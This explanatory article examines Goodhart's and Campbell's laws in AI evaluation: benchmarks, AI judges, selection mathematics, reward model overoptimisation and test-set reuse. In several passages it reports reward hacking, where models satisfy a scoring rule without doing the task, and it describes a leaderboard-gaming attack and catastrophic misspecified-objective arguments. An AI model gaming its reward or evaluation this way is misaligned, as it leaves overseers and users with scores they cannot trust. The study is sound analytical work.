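# Goodhart's Law in AI Evaluation and the Regress of Evaluating the Evaluators

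## What do Goodhart's law and Campbell's law say about AI evaluation?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number that measures something well tends to stop doing so once people use it to guide decisions. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. Campbell's law, a similar idea from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, came out of research on schools, police forces and welfare programmes. Both come up often in discussions of AI because the people who build, buy and regulate AI systems judge them largely by test scores, which the builders work hard to raise.

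### How an AI model gets a score

The most common kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A school mathematics benchmark might hold a thousand problems with known solutions. A program gives the model each problem, compares its final number with the stored one, and reports the share that match. If the tasks are to repair faulty code, the program might instead run each repaired version through a set of hidden checks. Someone, often the benchmark's makers, then ranks many models on a public leaderboard.

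Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving medical advice, have no answer key, and paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use an AI judge, a language model that receives instructions, the question and one or more answers, and returns a mark or picks the better answer.

An audit is broader. Someone inside or outside the company examines an AI system, or the company itself, against stated requirements, such as that the model must refuse to help make weapons. Auditors may use benchmarks, AI judges, documents and interviews.

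Developers use evaluation results to decide which trial version of a model to keep and which training methods to drop. Customers use them to choose a supplier, and regulators or a company's own safety staff may use them to decide whether a model can go on sale. For all of these people, the score is a measure that stands in for the goal they care about, such as whether the model will write sound software in their own office. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the relation as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Raising the measure without a matching rise in the goal is gaming, whether or not anyone intends it.

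One precaution is to evaluate the evaluation, for example by comparing an AI judge's marks with those of human experts or by checking a benchmark's answer key for mistakes. This is called meta-evaluation, and the experts and checkers it relies on can also be wrong.

### Goodhart's remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose an intermediate target they might be able to control, the quantity of money. This required a stable relationship between money and the rest of the economy. Economists at the Bank of England, where Goodhart worked, had fitted equations relating the stock of money to incomes, prices and interest rates, and the equations seemed to work.

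Then in 1971 the authorities abolished ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up the agreement that had fixed their interest rates. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. Broad money, or M3, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew more than predicted in nine of the ten. In eight of those, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, its typical error over the earlier period. The equation for narrow money, or M1, was off by that much in only two quarters.

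*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains that while the banks fixed their rates together, the gap between lending and deposit rates never changed, so equations fitted to those years could not show what would happen if it did. After the reform, the banks competed for deposits and the gap narrowed, sometimes becoming negative. A company could then borrow from one bank, deposit the loan at another and make a profit. Each turn of this "merry-go-round" added to M3 without anyone producing or buying anything. Goodhart thought much of the growth in M3 was artificial, and had warned before the reform that M3 would be misleading afterwards. He preferred M1, but one of the objections he listed was that M3 was "currently hallowed as the 'official index'", and popular benchmarks are hard to retire for a similar reason.

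Goodhart's law dates from a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies Goodhart's paper on British monetary management as the first to mention it. Goodhart remarked that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to an interviewer quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart later said he was better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for his serious articles.

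*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would have little effect, because couples can marry and have children without rings.

The remark rested on thin evidence. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account evidently by Goodhart, calls it "just some limited empirical observation", though it adds that the breakdowns seemed worst in the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. The British episode also does not isolate the effect of targeting, because the 1971 reform changed how banks behaved in several ways at once. It does show that a regularity can fail because the conditions behind it have changed, even when nobody cheats. A benchmark depends on a similar regularity, namely that among models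 built in the usual ways, the ones that score higher also do better at real work. New training methods can break that link even if no developer intends it.

### Campbell's schools and police forces

Campbell came to the problem from programme evaluation, the study of whether social programmes work. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

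His clearest example is a schooling experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. Campbell thought achievement tests could well be valuable under "normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once the scores became the aim, they lost their value as indicators and the teaching suffered.

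Campbell also described police departments that politicians judged by clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and according to the research he cites, some probably confessed to burglaries they had not committed. This practice distorted both the crime figures and the sentences burglars received.

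Goodhart's law describes a loss of information, in which a regularity collapses and misleads whoever relied on it. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity being measured. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* draws much the same distinction, and repeats a suggestion that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart usually mean Campbell. The difference matters in practice for AI. A buyer can ignore a programming benchmark that has merely stopped showing which model programs best. But if developers have spent months training models towards whatever the benchmark rewards, at the expense of qualities it leaves out, ignoring the score will not restore those qualities.

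Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal" and proposed the law for "at least" the United States. He compared vote counts with the census in Chicago, where people trusted the census more even though elaborate precautions surrounded the vote counts and very few surrounded the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently almost nobody had used the census for political decisions. By that reasoning, an obscure benchmark with sloppy security may be more informative than a famous one with excellent security, because nobody has had a reason to attack the obscure one.

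There is some dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that the two worked independently and that Campbell was first. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, but neither paper was published until 1976. Counting Campbell's earlier formulations, which Jeff Rodamar has traced back to 1969, strengthens the case that he came first.

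Neither Goodhart nor Campbell wrote the famous sentence about measures and targets. In 1996 Keith Hoskin, writing on the history of accountability, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made the wording more concise a year later in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities. Her example was the 2.1, an upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Similarly, a benchmark on which every leading model scores 95 per cent does little to distinguish those models.

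The new wording is catchier and makes a stronger claim. Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that a thermostat targets the temperature it measures without making the measurement unreliable, and that a campaign against smallpox can safely count smallpox cases. He thinks Goodhart's point applies when people target a stand-in for what they want, and that the remedy is to target the thing itself. He would rename "teaching to the test" as "not testing for the outcomes you want". His argument seems right about thermostats but only half right about Texarkana, where even a perfectly chosen test would have failed once the contractors were teaching its answers. Davies grants that gaming is a wider problem than the one Goodhart had in mind. AI developers can also seldom follow his advice exactly, because buyers want good performance on work that nobody has given the model yet.

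### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is the standard attempt to separate them. They imagine a regulator (whoever chooses among the options) who cannot observe the goal and so accepts only options that pass some threshold on a measure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the measure and the goal collapse. They distinguish four variants of this effect.

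In the **regressional** variant, choosing by an imperfect measure also means choosing for its errors. Suppose a developer trains fifty versions of a model, each able to solve 70 per cent of a certain kind of problem, and tests them all on the same 200 questions. Luck alone will move a typical score by about three points. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the fifty will score around 77 per cent, but it can be expected to score only about 70 per cent on new questions. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, "just use Bayes", which here means reducing a high score by the amount probably due to luck. The two views are compatible because the discount corrects the estimate without removing the noise. Something similar may have happened to the central banks, since each tended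 to pick the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and such a record is partly luck.

**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when hard selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose a benchmark for summaries awards a point for every fact carried over from the original article. Among ordinary summaries, those with more facts may well be better, but a model trained to get the highest possible score copies out the whole article. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

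In the **causal** variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose models that solve chess puzzles well also tend to plan well, because larger training runs improve both. If a developer drills a model on chess puzzles to improve its planning, the puzzle score rises but the planning doesn't improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, which scores answers during training much as an AI judge does. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. If the reward model learns to favour length, training against it will produce longer answers that are no better. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the variant as a non-causal relationship between measure and goal, but Manheim and Garrabrant's version is broader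 and doesn't require the regulator to misunderstand anything. For example, someone with an accurate model of the wind can still make its predictions wrong by building many windmills.

In the **adversarial** variant, another party exploits the measure for its own aims. If a government department promises a contract to whichever company tops a leaderboard, a company might pay people to write thousands of training examples that closely resemble the test questions. This is the same problem as in Texarkana, and Manheim and Garrabrant connect the variant to Campbell's law. The other party can also be the AI model. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate their scoring, and warned that its results might not hold once models could. Models have since learned to satisfy a scoring rule without doing the task, which researchers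 call reward hacking.

The variants often occur together, and telling them apart matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of luck on the ranking, but it does very little about a company training on questions similar to those on the test.

Campbell noticed that a few indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted to know why. Will people, or models, inevitably game every measure that matters? And if the defence is to check the evaluators, does each check need another check in turn, without end?

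## When does optimising a measure make it useless or harmful?

Part of the answer is mathematical. Suppose a company has many trial models and keeps those with the highest benchmark scores. The company sees only the score M in the relation M = G + ξ, not the goal G or the discrepancy ξ. Will the models it keeps also have a high G, and does that change as the company becomes choosier?

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* studies this by tracking the correlation between M and G among the items that survive selection. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1.) Treating optimisation as selection omits a lot, most importantly that developers react to tests, which makes evaluation a game between two parties. But it describes choosing among finished models well, and it is a fair first approximation to training, which also keeps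 whatever scores highly.

### When large errors are very rare

The easiest case is when G and ξ are independent and normally distributed. Suppose both have a mean of 0, G has a variance of 1, and ξ has a variance of 0.25. M then has a variance of 1.25, and its correlation with G, written ρ, is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

Suppose the company keeps the top 1 per cent of models by M. In any normal distribution, the top 1 per cent lie on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of M is about 1.12, so the selected models have an average M of 2.98. G accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of the variance in M, and with normal variables it also accounts for 80 per cent of a high score on average. The selected models therefore have an average G of about 2.38, and the remaining 0.60 is error that raised their scores. Selecting on G directly would have given an average G of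 2.67, so the company loses about 11 per cent of the possible gain to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

The correlation falls much more, from 0.89 to about 0.53 among the top 1 per cent and about 0.35 among the top one in a million. *On Goodhart's law* proves that in the normal case it tends to zero, though extremely slowly. Yet the average G of the one-in-a-million models is 4.4, far above the 2.38 of the top 1 per cent. So a leaderboard can be nearly useless for ranking its own top ten, and in that sense cease "to be a good measure", but still be a very good way of finding ten strong models.

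Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and find much the same thing. If G and ξ are jointly normal and G varies more than ξ, the average goal keeps rising and the correlation still goes to zero, however G and ξ are related.

### When large errors are less rare

In a normal distribution, an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error falls far more slowly as its size increases. In a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, doubling the size of an error might make it about six times rarer, whatever its original size. City sizes and financial returns roughly follow power laws.

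Consider an example with almost the same correlation as before, ρ = 0.9. The goal G is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. The discrepancy is independent of the goal and follows a power law with exponent 3.5, the value used in one of the paper's illustrations. Keeping the top 10 per cent by M gives an average G of about 0.90. Keeping the top 1 per cent gives only 0.78, and keeping the top 0.1 per cent gives 0.63, so the company gets worse models as it selects more strictly.

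This happens because G never exceeds 1. A score of 3 needs an error of at least 2, and errors that large are almost as common among poor items as among good ones. At the extreme, choosing by M amounts to choosing by error, and the average G returns to 0.5, as if the company had picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for a broad class of cases in which the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail. "Catastrophic" is a slightly strong word for losing the benefit of selection.

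The result reverses if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. When a few models are exceptionally good and errors are modest, very high scores mostly reflect real quality, and the correlation between score and goal among the top items approaches 1.

*On Goodhart's law* derives a rule of thumb from the power-law case that selection should be no sharper than the top √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. This means keeping at least the top 48 per cent at ρ = 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at ρ = 0.99. Safely choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal case, the limit for ρ = 0.99 is about one in 50 billion.

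The rule applies only with a bounded goal, an independent power-law discrepancy and a correlation very close to 1, and even then it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the example above, the rule sets the limit at the top 48 per cent, although the average goal keeps improving until about the top 10 per cent. In the paper's example where the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the discrepancy, the trouble starts only at around one item in four million, while the rule would put it near one in 256. These limitations don't affect the qualitative point that two measures with the same overall correlation can behave completely differently at the top.

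A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its errors have no heavy tail. But choosing the top scorers can still fail if a few errors are large compared with the real differences between models. Suppose 1,000 models have true abilities that span 30 points. The scores of 995 are off by a point or two, and the other five trained on the answers and gained 40 points. A buyer who shortlists the top 100 will get mostly good models, but one who takes the top five will get only those that trained on the answers.

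### When the errors depend on the goal

If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selecting items above some score never leaves the company worse off on average than not selecting. A better item needs less luck to reach that score, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. The gain may still shrink to nothing, as in the power-law example.

Without independence this protection disappears, and independence is a lot to ask. Consider an AI judge that marks very good and very bad answers exactly right but is erratic about middling ones. Kwa and colleagues give a numerical version, in which G is normal with variance 1 and the error has variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality and have light tails, yet hard selection fails, because the highest scores nearly all go to middling answers that got lucky.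 (The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0. It is actually 1, since the luckiest answers bunch at the top of the erratic band, but in either case quality stops improving.)

Optimising a measure is more harmful if its largest errors fall on the worst items, as when an AI judge occasionally gives top marks to fluent nonsense. *On Goodhart's law* constructs a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, G, averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of G, but has a slightly heavier tail where G is lower. In this case, the average G of the selected items falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

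Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a related case, in which the goal cannot go below zero and large errors are likely only when it is close to zero. Selection then drives the average goal down to zero. It falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, because a large error is then a surer sign of a bad item. So a light tail does not reliably make selection safe either.

*On Goodhart's law* also simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have been shown. The measure is the user's predicted satisfaction, and the prediction is wrong only because it underestimates how easily the user is swayed. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the goal scored 56,539 on it, while the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal. The simulation is too simple to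 be evidence about real platforms, as the paper acknowledges, but no one wrote the measure's errors in by hand, and they all came from one wrong number for how easily the user is swayed.

The 2024 paper calls Goodhart's law strong when the correlation among the selected items turns negative, while the 2025 paper calls it strong when selection drives the goal to its minimum. The power-law example is strong in the 2024 sense but only weak in the 2025 sense. The table uses the 2025 definitions, which describe what the person selecting ends up with.

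| Form of Goodhart's law | Correlation of M and G among the selected | Average G as selection sharpens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | Independent errors, with a heavier tail on the goal |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum, or without limit | Goal and discrepancy both normal |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays short of its maximum | Bounded goal with independent power-law errors |
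| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | Largest errors on the worst items |

The "weak" row covers a wide range of outcomes, including a goal that levels off just short of its best value and one that ends up well below where it started without reaching the bottom.

### Training against a reward model

Developers use measures to train models as well as to choose between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then gradually adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how answer quality changes during this adjustment.

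Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. They optimised using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest.

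To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much the probabilities of different answers have shifted from those of the starting model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the formula implies answers worse than the starting model's. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, but the size of the language model being trained made little difference.

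Independent normal errors cannot explain these curves, because they would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. To test whether the errors were heavy-tailed instead, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and also searched for texts with extremely high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found no dramatically high ones. They think the likelier explanation is dependence, meaning that whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make an answer bad. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

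The usual safeguard is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, but Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score would then rise sharply, while its KL divergence from the starting point stayed close to zero and its real quality stayed the same. Best-of-n seems safer. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), it avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of moderately heavy tails, because even a very large n raises the reward only slowly.

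The 2022 study found no clean rule for how the amount of human feedback affects the outcome. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It repeats the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows like √min(log N, K), where N is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Raising K much above log N is pointless at best, because the feedback contains too little information to support the extra optimisation.

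More feedback therefore brings only small gains. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log N, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40 per cent. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to N or √N, but they are less able to distinguish √log N from log N, which fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

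In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained new models on creative writing, using as reward models AI judges that read two stories and named the better one. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others just answered. A larger judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, served as the gold standard. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often than the answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the answer-only judge produced the model with the higher peak gold rating. One model trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart, trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, peaked at 961.

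A cautious conclusion is that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is weak evidence of how reliable it will be once a model is training against it. This looks like the extremal variant of Goodhart's Law, since training moves the model away from anything those examples cover. The results don't establish that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently and the gold standard was itself an answer-only judge. A follow-up with a different AI judge as the reference was inconclusive.

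All three experiments use another model's output as the "true" quality, so they can measure how far a proxy drifts from that gold standard but cannot detect errors in the gold standard itself.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a measure can be designed so that raising it never lowers the goal. It considers an agent that collects rewards by following a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy reward (the measure) and a true reward (the goal) are "hackable" if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

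"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards the robot only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less.

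The proxy is safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. If the robot can clean a room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse robot above a better one. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a 60 per cent chance, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom with a 50 per cent chance, earns only 0.5 on the proxy but has a true reward of 1.5.

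Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent's policies can vary continuously in every direction, every proxy is hackable except those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and useless ones that give every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is therefore like a flat, tilted surface above a map of the possible policies. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward tilt in different directions, then from any point in the interior of the map there is a step that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy does not prevent this, since there is still room to step in every direction.

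Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward exist for nearly any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small missing condition that rules out a degenerate case. The result offers little reassurance about language models, because training adjusts their behaviour through billions of continuous parameters.

But the definition is extremely strict. A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. The definition even counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The measure in the normal example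 would also fail a similar standard, since it often ranks a worse model above a better one, yet selecting by it captured 89 per cent of the possible gain.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, based on a policy the developer already has, such as the model before training. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under this base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that paper's definition of hacking as the case where the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Whether that happens depends on the proxy's errors and on how hard the developer optimises.

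### What is inevitable

Some loss is almost inevitable. Choosing a given number of items by M can never beat choosing the same number by G, and matches it only if M happens to pick equally good items. The loss may be small, as in the normal case, and a more accurate measure reduces it. For selection by score to cause harm, meaning that it leaves us worse off than we would be without the measure, the errors must depend on the goal in an unfavourable way, and the selection must be strict enough to reach them.

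In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the strongest argument that harm is the normal outcome. They consider an AI agent that maximises a fixed objective about outcomes in a complicated world. An agent running a power grid at random would probably achieve little, but an extremely capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective could do enormous damage, because most ways of rearranging the world are bad for people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent ends up with a catastrophic outcome unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

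Much of this argument depends on the premise that nearly all outcomes are close to worthless, and that a capable agent with the wrong objective would reach one of them. That seems plausible for a very powerful agent that can act freely, but much less so for a company choosing among fifty versions of a chatbot. Even in this argument, the harm depends on how capable the agent is.

None of these conditions is easy to check, because nobody observes ξ directly. One can infer almost nothing about the extremes from a high correlation across ordinary models, as the two examples with a correlation of about 0.9 show. A buyer can get the most useful evidence by testing the few highest-scoring models in some other way, ideally on the work they are meant to do.

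## Did years of competition on the same test sets ruin them?

Competition mostly did not ruin the test sets, at least before large language models. In the 2010s, thousands of researchers competed on a handful of public test sets, repeatedly testing new versions of their models on the same questions, which statistics textbooks warn against. When researchers later built new test sets, the models scored lower, but their ranking barely changed. This is the best evidence that a measure can stay useful after it becomes a target.

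### What statistics predicts

Developers estimate how well a model will do on new data by holding back part of their data as a test set and scoring the finished model on it. The score is a fair estimate if they do this once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyse what happens when people use the same test set repeatedly.

Suppose people score k models on n test items. If they fix all k models in advance, the largest error in any score is unlikely to be much more than √(log k / n). This error comes from ordinary luck, as with the best of fifty versions in the earlier example. Going from a thousand models to a million raises it by only about 40 per cent. If people instead choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n). This is adaptive overfitting, in which a test set becomes a less accurate measure because developers keep choosing models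 by their scores on it. With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, and leaving out constants, the first formula gives about 0.03 and the second about 0.3, which would be much larger than the differences between most models.

A simple attack shows how the larger error can arise. Suppose the test consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50 per cent, and answers each question by majority vote among those. The kept lists average only about 50.4 per cent, but their small advantages add up, and the vote scores around 57 per cent. The same contestant would score 50 per cent on new questions. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 hidden answers, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, while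 accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives contestants less feedback. The organiser compares each submission with the same contestant's previous best. If the new score beats it by a set margin, the contestant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most a hundred times, so very little information about the hidden answers leaks, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows roughly like the cube root of (log k / n), which is about 0.1 in the example above.

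The guarantee covers only each contestant's best score so far. It also assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds.

Blum and Hardt also reran a real contest under the Ladder, using 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting in the original contest. Blum and Hardt suggested that this was because a developer who uses the test set only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is, in effect, already following the Ladder.

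### What researchers found when they rebuilt the tests

ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, was the central benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten categories, was a smaller benchmark used alongside it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had paid online workers check them under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original set.

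They then tested a decade's worth of models. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Under a more lenient scoring rule, which gives credit if any of five guesses is correct, its drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

The drops in accuracy don't follow the pattern that overfitting would produce. The newest models had been through the most rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they tended to lose the least. One early CIFAR-10 model fell from 85.6 to 73.1 per cent, while the best one fell only from 98.4 to 95.5. Across all the models, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

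Sampling luck could explain a drop of a point or so, but not eleven. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the ImageNet scores returned almost to their original level. Harder images could still be hiding a small amount of overfitting, or every model could have overfitted by the same amount. But the results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that ten years of rising scores were an artefact of the test.

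The models' ranking changed little. AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in 2012, came 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The model that ranked first on the original test fell to third and the fourth-ranked model rose to first, but they were only 0.4 points apart on the original test and both scored 72.2 per cent on the new one. We would expect this pattern in the normal case described earlier.

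Studies in other fields found similar results. Kaggle contestants see a public ranking throughout a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final result. To check for overfitting, Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers and reached the same conclusion about handwritten digits, the Netflix film-rating prize and several other benchmarks. They warn that most of these studies concern classification, and that overfitting may be worse on tests where the model predicts a quantity.

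For language, the main study built four new test sets for SQuAD, in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The best SQuAD scores had risen from around 50 to over 95 since 2016. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports no evidence of adaptive overfitting on the new Wikipedia set, despite more than five years of heavy use of SQuAD. The other three sets used different kinds of text. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) reports that models did worse on these, by an amount that depended strongly on the source, while people did about equally well on all four. So the SQuAD scores were reliable for Wikipedia questions but a poor measure of reading in general.

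Even here, a model's old score closely predicted its new one, and the models' ranking usually stayed the same. Miller later examined more than 100,000 models under some 60 changes of data and found the same straight-line relationship in most cases. In terms of M = G + ξ, the gap ξ between the old score and performance on the new data was often large, but it was similar for models of similar quality, so it usually didn't change their ranking.

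Miller adds that reuse did so little harm partly because competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get about 80 per cent on a 10,000-item test. If their mistakes were unrelated, luck would typically move the gap between them by nearly 0.6 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 4 per cent of items, luck moves the gap by about 0.2 points. Picking the highest scorer from a thousand models therefore exaggerates its accuracy much less when the models are similar than when they are unrelated.

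### Rankings against scores

The rebuilt ImageNet still used the same categories, the same source and the same trained models. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the field would have made the same discoveries with a completely different dataset. Their dataset also has 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, but they chose categories unlike ImageNet's, which include 147 kinds of dog. They selected web images by caption alone and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

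They then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch on ImageNot, each with the same tuning budget. Accuracy ran from about 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both, and the relative improvements from one to the next were about the same size. Bad labels seem to matter less than one would expect, because randomly scattered errors lower every score and shrink the gaps between models without favouring any one model.

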